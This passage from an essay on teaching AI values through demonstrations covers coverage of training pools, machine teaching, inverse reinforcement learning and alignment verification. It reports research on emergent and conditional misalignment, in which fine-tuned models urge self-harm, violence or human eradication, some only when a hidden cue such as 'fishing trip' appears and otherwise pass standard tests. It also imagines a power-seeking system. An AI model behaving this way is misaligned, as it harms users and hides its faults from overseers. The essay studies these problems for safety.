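The Sener–Savarese bound is a mathematical version of this argument, and its smoothness assumptions correspond to premise 2. Developers who have a sample of the situations that matter can use calculations on the prompts to help check premise 1. The other three premises depend on the right answers and on how the model learns.

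### Situations that nobody put in the pool

A pool contains only situations that someone has recorded or imagined, and the most serious decisions may be unlike any of them. *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes an otherwise flawless system noticing that humans are a tiny share of the beings it could help or harm. In another of its examples, a system realises that it could influence the people around it so that the world runs in ways almost everyone would prefer. An assistant trained on requests for addresses has no demonstration close to either case. Measuring distance may not reveal this gap, because a feature map made for chat could place both cases near ordinary questions about ethics.

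Developers can respond by adding scenarios that involve such decisions to the pool. The essay proposes generating many scenarios for each key decision and giving them a small share of the training, with most of the rest still going to the model's expected uses. This deals with any kind of situation that someone can name in advance.

But a demonstration may not settle a model's behaviour if the rest of its training points the other way. The essay imagines developers who train a system to seek power ruthlessly and reason very well, then add a final round of training in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant. The author expects a strong reasoner to decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. The essay offers no experiment on this, and its example is deliberately extreme. Still, the example raises the question of whether the demonstrations agree with everything else the model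 has learned, which a coverage score does not measure.

### An exception that depends on three features

The privacy rule allows sharing without consent when someone's safety is at stake. Now suppose the person asking for a woman's address is a violent former partner, and the danger is that he will find her. The developers add an exception: do not disclose if the asker is the source of the danger, unless the person has knowingly agreed. (She might have agreed to meet him with a mediator, for example.)

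An eleventh yes/no feature records whether the asker has threatened the person. The exception changes the right response only when there is no consent, safety is at stake and the asker has threatened her, so it depends on three features together.

A set that covers every pair of values can miss this combination. If the new feature takes over the politeness column in the six-request covering array, the array still contains every pair of values for its ten features. But its only emergency without consent is the fifth request, which has a 0 in that column. The exception therefore changes none of the six correct responses, and a model could reproduce them all and still give her address to the man she is hiding from.

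Covering larger combinations solves this problem. The twelve Plackett–Burman requests have an unused eleventh column, and if the new feature goes there, the exception appears once or twice. Further exceptions need more requests, because covering every combination of t yes/no features takes at least 2ᵗ requests, or 64 for six features.

None of this helps if nobody thinks of the feature. Without the eleventh column, a request from an ambulance crew and one from the former partner can have identical vectors. The distance between them is zero but they need opposite responses, so no covering radius is small enough to make premise 2 true.

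A defender of coverage can reply that developers should use a feature map that places morally different cases far apart, which would make Premise 2 true by construction. However, building such a map requires knowing which features can change the right answer, and that is much of what the demonstrations were meant to teach. The reply still has some merit, because experts may find it easier to list features that could matter than to write down the complete rule. Matched pairs can then test whether each listed feature changes the answer.

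### One wrong answer among twenty-four

In a small set, each demonstration stands for many cases. If developers write one response for each combination of consent and safety, a single wrong response could mislead the model on 256 of the 1,024 requests. If each response has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a set of 24 has a 38% chance of containing at least one error. A set of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors, but correct responses to similar requests would usually outnumber them.

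A small set helps because experts can check all of it. If a review catches four errors in five, the chance that an error remains among the 24 falls to about 9%. Review works less well when reviewers share the writer's mistake or disagree about the right response.

### When training spreads

Premise 4 implies that a demonstration affects behaviour only in similar situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported a counterexample, now called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity.

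Domingues and colleagues measured how far this happens across eight open-weight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test prompts from the same subject as the training. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, they scored the change as

(r′ − r)/(1 − r).

The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. The lowest figure may be misleading, because the training method changed only part of that model's unusual architecture. The highest may partly reflect lost ability, since Ministral's scores on capability tests fell by 6.7 points.

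Twelve of the datasets also had control models, trained on the same prompts with good responses. The controls' bad behaviour barely increased, so the harm came from the responses, not the prompts.

The best defence of premise 4 is that the spread follows a pattern. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 user prompts, each of which could be answered in a harmful way, lay from the centre of the harmful training data. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's response tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the response to a single prompt, because the paper averaged prompts in groups of up to twenty and reported the layer of each model with the best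 correlation. Still, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict where it appears.

So nearness does matter, but it depends on the features the model responds to, including some that a designer might ignore. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar sensitivity to length. A model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and then to resist further bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further training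 on risky advice misaligned the model again.

The spread can also stay hidden from ordinary tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% but rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not remove the problem.

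This makes a cluster of flawed responses more dangerous than its size suggests. If the responses about one topic share a fault, that topic may become a cue for wider bad behaviour. The work on transfer between values showed that the effects of good training spread too, so developers often want premise 4 to be false. They have to look for side effects well outside the covered space, using some prompts that share the training's form and subject and some that do not.

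### Two examples for a threshold

Even if the demonstrations are correct and the model fits them all, several rules may fit them and still disagree on cases they don't cover. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the right rule can choose examples that lead a learner to it.

The standard illustration is a threshold on a line. Suppose the severity of an emergency runs from 0 to 1, and the right response is "share" above some threshold and "decline" below it. A learner needs about 1,000 random examples to locate the threshold to within 0.001, or about 10 if it can choose each case based on earlier answers, according to Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples at any level of precision, one just below the threshold and one just above.

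The teaching dimension of a rule is the size of the smallest set of examples that rules out every other rule the learner might consider. For a class of rules, it is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule in the class. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) credits the idea to Goldman and Kearns (1995). If severity is measured in whole steps, a threshold inside the range has a teaching dimension of two, because a "decline" example and a "share" example on adjacent steps leave only one possible threshold.

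In the privacy example, the number of demonstrations needed depends on which rules the learner might consider. With ten yes/no features, there are 472 rules that use at most two of them. Demonstrating the right response to four requests that differ only in consent and safety eliminates every rule that ignores either feature, because such a rule would give the same response to two requests that need different ones. The remaining rules use exactly those two features, and the four responses determine which one is right. The teaching dimension of the privacy rule in this class is therefore four, whereas developers who did not know which two features mattered used 24 requests to be sure of identifying it. If the privacy rule includes the exception about threats and the learner considers rules that use up to three features, the teaching dimension is eight.

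Now suppose the learner considers rules of any kind. If all four requests are polite, the rule "share if the message is polite and there is consent or danger" fits them. So does a rule that gives the right response to those four requests and the wrong one to the other 1,020. When every rule is possible, the teaching dimension is 1,024, so the examples must cover every request to identify the rule.

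Real learners favour some rules over others, and a teacher who knows how they choose can use this. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) gives the example of a support vector machine, which puts its threshold halfway between the nearest examples on either side. Two examples, one on each side of the true threshold and equally far from it, therefore teach the machine that threshold exactly, even if they are far apart.

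The same dependence can make correct examples misleading. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that fits a line y = θx but shrinks its estimate of θ towards zero, as ridge regression does. From one example (x, y), it estimates

θ̂ = xy/(x² + λ),

where λ is the strength of the shrinkage. Suppose the true slope is 2 and λ = 1. The correct example (1, 2) teaches a slope of 1. To teach a slope of 2 with one example at x = 1, the teacher has to give the false answer y = 4. An honest teacher could repeat the correct example instead, but even twenty copies give only 1.90. If the teacher does not know λ, no finite set of examples is certain to teach the slope exactly.

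Developers fine-tuning a language model are in a similar position, because they don't know all the rules it might learn or which it is most likely to learn. The cheese experiment, in which identical demonstrations taught two different values, is an example. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a teacher with partial knowledge can test the learner between lessons and update its estimate of how the learner works. Developers could do this by choosing demonstrations in rounds and testing the model after each round.

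### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

The rules considered so far map each situation to a response. A more ambitious aim is to recover the purpose of the behaviour. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning represent this purpose as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and assume that the demonstrator acts to collect as much reward as possible over time. If they knew the reward function, they could predict how the demonstrator would act in a changed environment, where copying past behaviour might no longer make sense.

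The difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that make the observed behaviour optimal. This set is large and always includes a constant reward, which makes every action equally good.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open for a demonstrator whose choices are partly random. Let π(a|s) be the probability that it takes action a in situation s, and let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that situation s′ follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and λ sets how random the choices are. For any function v at all, the reward

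f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. Here v(s) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from situation s onwards, including a bonus for random choice, and the behaviour does not determine it. With ten situations and four actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. Perfect knowledge of the behaviour supplies 30 independent facts, because the four probabilities in each situation must sum to one, so ten numbers remain free.

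The practical problem is telling whether the demonstrator values an action itself or the later results it expects. Suppose an assistant always asks for a person's consent before answering a request for her address. Asking may be rewarded for its own sake, or only because it often leads to consent. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as people reply. If the assistant moves to a service where nobody can reply, it should keep asking under the first explanation and stop under the second.

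Watching the demonstrator in both services would help distinguish the explanations. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition that two environments must meet. These results are a reason to vary the consequences of each action, as well as the topic and wording of the requests.

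### Teaching a reward with few demonstrations

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the ambiguity by setting an easier goal. They accept any reward that leads to the right behaviour in the given environment, and look for the smallest set of demonstrations that guarantees the learner will infer such a reward.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. If a is an optimal action and b is any alternative, the weights must satisfy

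w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Each such inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half, and the weights that satisfy all of them are the ones that make the intended behaviour optimal. The algorithm first computes these inequalities for every situation and uses linear programming to discard those that follow from the others. It then generates candidate demonstrations and finds which of the remaining inequalities each would reveal. It repeatedly picks the demonstration that reveals the most uncovered inequalities, until all are covered. This is the greedy method for set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible.

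The privacy rule gives a small example. Let declining have a reward of 0 and sharing a reward of w₀ + w₁c + w₂s, where c and s mark consent and danger. The four kinds of request require

- w₀ < 0 (neither)
- w₀ + w₁ > 0 (consent only)
- w₀ + w₂ > 0 (danger only)
- w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0 (both).

The first two inequalities imply that w₁ is positive, and adding w₁ to the third gives the fourth. The algorithm would therefore demonstrate the first three kinds of request and leave out the last. Leaving it out is safe only if the features' effects are additive. A learner that could also weight the product of consent and danger might fit the three demonstrations and still decline when both are present.

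Brown and Niekum tested the set-cover algorithm on 20 random grid worlds with eight features. It chose 17 single-step demonstrations on average, and the learner then took a wrong action in 0.7% of situations. An earlier method, which selects demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of possible weights, stopped after 8 demonstrations, and the learner then took a wrong action in 19% of situations. The earlier method also took almost three hours, compared with about a second for set cover.

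They state the algorithm's guarantee as 1 − 1/e, the same 63% bound that applies to facility location with a fixed budget. To reveal every inequality, the algorithm can need more demonstrations than the smallest possible set, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities. The guarantee also requires error-free demonstrations (premise 3) and a teacher who already knows the reward and the best behaviour.

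### Taking the learned reward somewhere new

An ambiguous reward is harmless if every candidate leads to the same decisions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues turn this into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They group rewards that no amount of data from a given source can distinguish, then check whether all the rewards in a group give the same result in the intended use. Optimal demonstrations pass this test when the rewards are used to find optimal behaviour in a fixed environment, although they leave the reward more ambiguous than almost any other source does.

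In a changed environment the result is much worse. Suppose an assistant sends an address to an account it cannot verify, which belongs to the person's family half the time and to a stranger otherwise. Demonstrations reflect only the average reward of sending it, so they cannot distinguish these three rewards:

| Reward if family | Reward if stranger | Average at 50% family | Average at 90% family |
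|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 3.4 |
| −8 | 10 | 1 | −6.2 |

If better checks later raise the family's share to 90%, the three rewards assign very different values to the same action. Skalse and colleagues prove that such differences can be arbitrarily large. If an action's consequences differ between the two environments, then for any average value one chooses, some reward that fits all the original data gives the action that value. The result holds for any data that depends only on the average reward of each action, and it assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome.

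The theorem means that the data alone do not prevent a learner from picking an absurd reward, though it does not imply that the learner will pick one. Good behaviour in the new environment therefore depends on the learner's other assumptions. A pretrained language model has plenty of these, many of them sensible, but nobody has written them down, and a guarantee would have to rely on them.

### Checking whether values match

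Even if demonstrations cannot guarantee that a robot learns the right values, a test might confirm afterwards that it has them. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines a robot as exactly aligned with a person if its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward function. The aim is a short test, like a driving test, that any robot can take.

Such a test exists if the robot maximises its own reward and that reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the person. The tester checks the robot's weights against inequalities like the ones above. In the privacy example, a robot with weights w₀ = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5 fails the third inequality because −1 + 0.5 is negative, so it would decline to share in an emergency without consent. The inequalities must be strict because a robot with all its weights at zero is indifferent between sharing and declining,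 so it could pass by luck and do something else later.

The tester can also ask which of two courses of action the robot prefers. In a driving simulation with artificial human preferences, Brown and colleagues built a perfectly accurate test from six such questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, a test was 72% accurate.

No one can verify a robot's exact alignment by observing its actions alone, because a robot that acts well once may act differently the next time it faces the same situation. This limit is serious for language models because a model's answer to a question about its preferences is itself an action, and developers cannot assume that the answer describes a fixed reward that governs the model's other actions.

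One theorem in the paper seems to avoid this limit, but only with very demanding queries. It states that two queries are enough to verify alignment, within a chosen tolerance, in every environment with the same situations and the same reward function. The tester has to build an environment for each query, and the robot has to reveal its entire policy there, meaning what it would do in every situation. For a language model, that would include its response to every possible prompt.

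### Examples, reasons and serious cases

These results bear on a disagreement about how to specify values. One position is to rely on examples alone, because people often recognise the right response without being able to state the rule behind it. Zhu and colleagues note that machine teaching applies to such teachers too. Writing a rule down too early could also lock in a crude version of it. Examples work reasonably well when new situations resemble old ones, because the rules that fit the examples then mostly imply the same response. They are a weak guide in situations where those rules imply different responses, and the stakes are often highest in those situations.

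A second position is to add reasons to the responses, or to also train on written principles, which can rule out wrong rules that the examples leave open. For example, four matched requests identify the privacy rule only if the learner ignores rules with more than two features. Adding the sentence "nothing matters here except consent and danger" removes the need for that condition, and the same four responses then determine the answer to all 1,024 requests. From examples alone, a learner that considers every possible rule would need all 1,024.

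The sentence works only if training makes the model act on it, and a model might learn to repeat a principle without applying it. The results from Kutasov and colleagues are encouraging but do not settle this. Principles also need examples to clarify the borderline cases of words such as "danger". Using principles and examples together is therefore more promising than choosing between them.

The third position is to choose demonstrations for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, however rare they are. A designer could multiply each prompt's distance from its nearest demonstration by the harm a wrong response would do, then choose the set of demonstrations that makes the largest product as small as possible. This prevents common cases from outweighing a rare emergency, as they could in an average. Its weakness is premise 1, since nobody can assign a harm to a situation they have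 not imagined.

The second and third positions are easy to combine. With 24 demonstrations, developers could show all eight combinations of consent, danger and threat in three very different settings, and give the reason in every response. The set would include the request from the violent former partner three times, although such requests might almost never appear in a random sample.

### Whose cases and whose answers

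All of this assumes that somebody has already chosen the right answers. In most work on teaching values, the developers or researchers chose them. Solaiman and Dennison, for example, wrote the positions that their 80 answers express, and Anthropic wrote the constitution behind its training data.

Some choices that look technical are also choices about values, even when a developer leaves them at their default settings. A pool drawn from real traffic represents the people who use the assistant, while the privacy rule mainly protects people who are absent from the conversation. If a user requests a woman's address, the pool contains the user's prompt but none from her. A feature map determines which differences between people and situations count, and a harm weight determines whose losses count for more.

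Disagreement over the answers is harder to handle. Suppose that severity runs from 0 to 100, and that 60% of experts would share an address without consent above 40, while the other 40% would share it only above 70. A majority vote on each case gives a threshold of 40. Two demonstrations, at 39 and 41, could teach that threshold precisely, but they would not show that 40% of the experts disagree with it for cases between 40 and 70. If developers instead assign each case to a random expert, the responses in that range will conflict. The model may then learn to share about 60% of the time in those cases, a policy that no expert holds.

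The theory of reward learning does not resolve this. Cao and colleagues proved that two demonstrators can reveal a reward, but their proof requires both to have the same reward. When people with different values supply the demonstrations, there may be no single reward to recover.

Developers can at least have several people answer each case without seeing one another's responses, and include some people who would be harmed by a mistake. A demonstration can teach the answers they agree on. When they disagree, the demonstrated response could be to ask for more information or to pass the request to a person with the authority to decide. Either response is also a position on the disputed case, and in an emergency the delay could be as harmful as a wrong answer.
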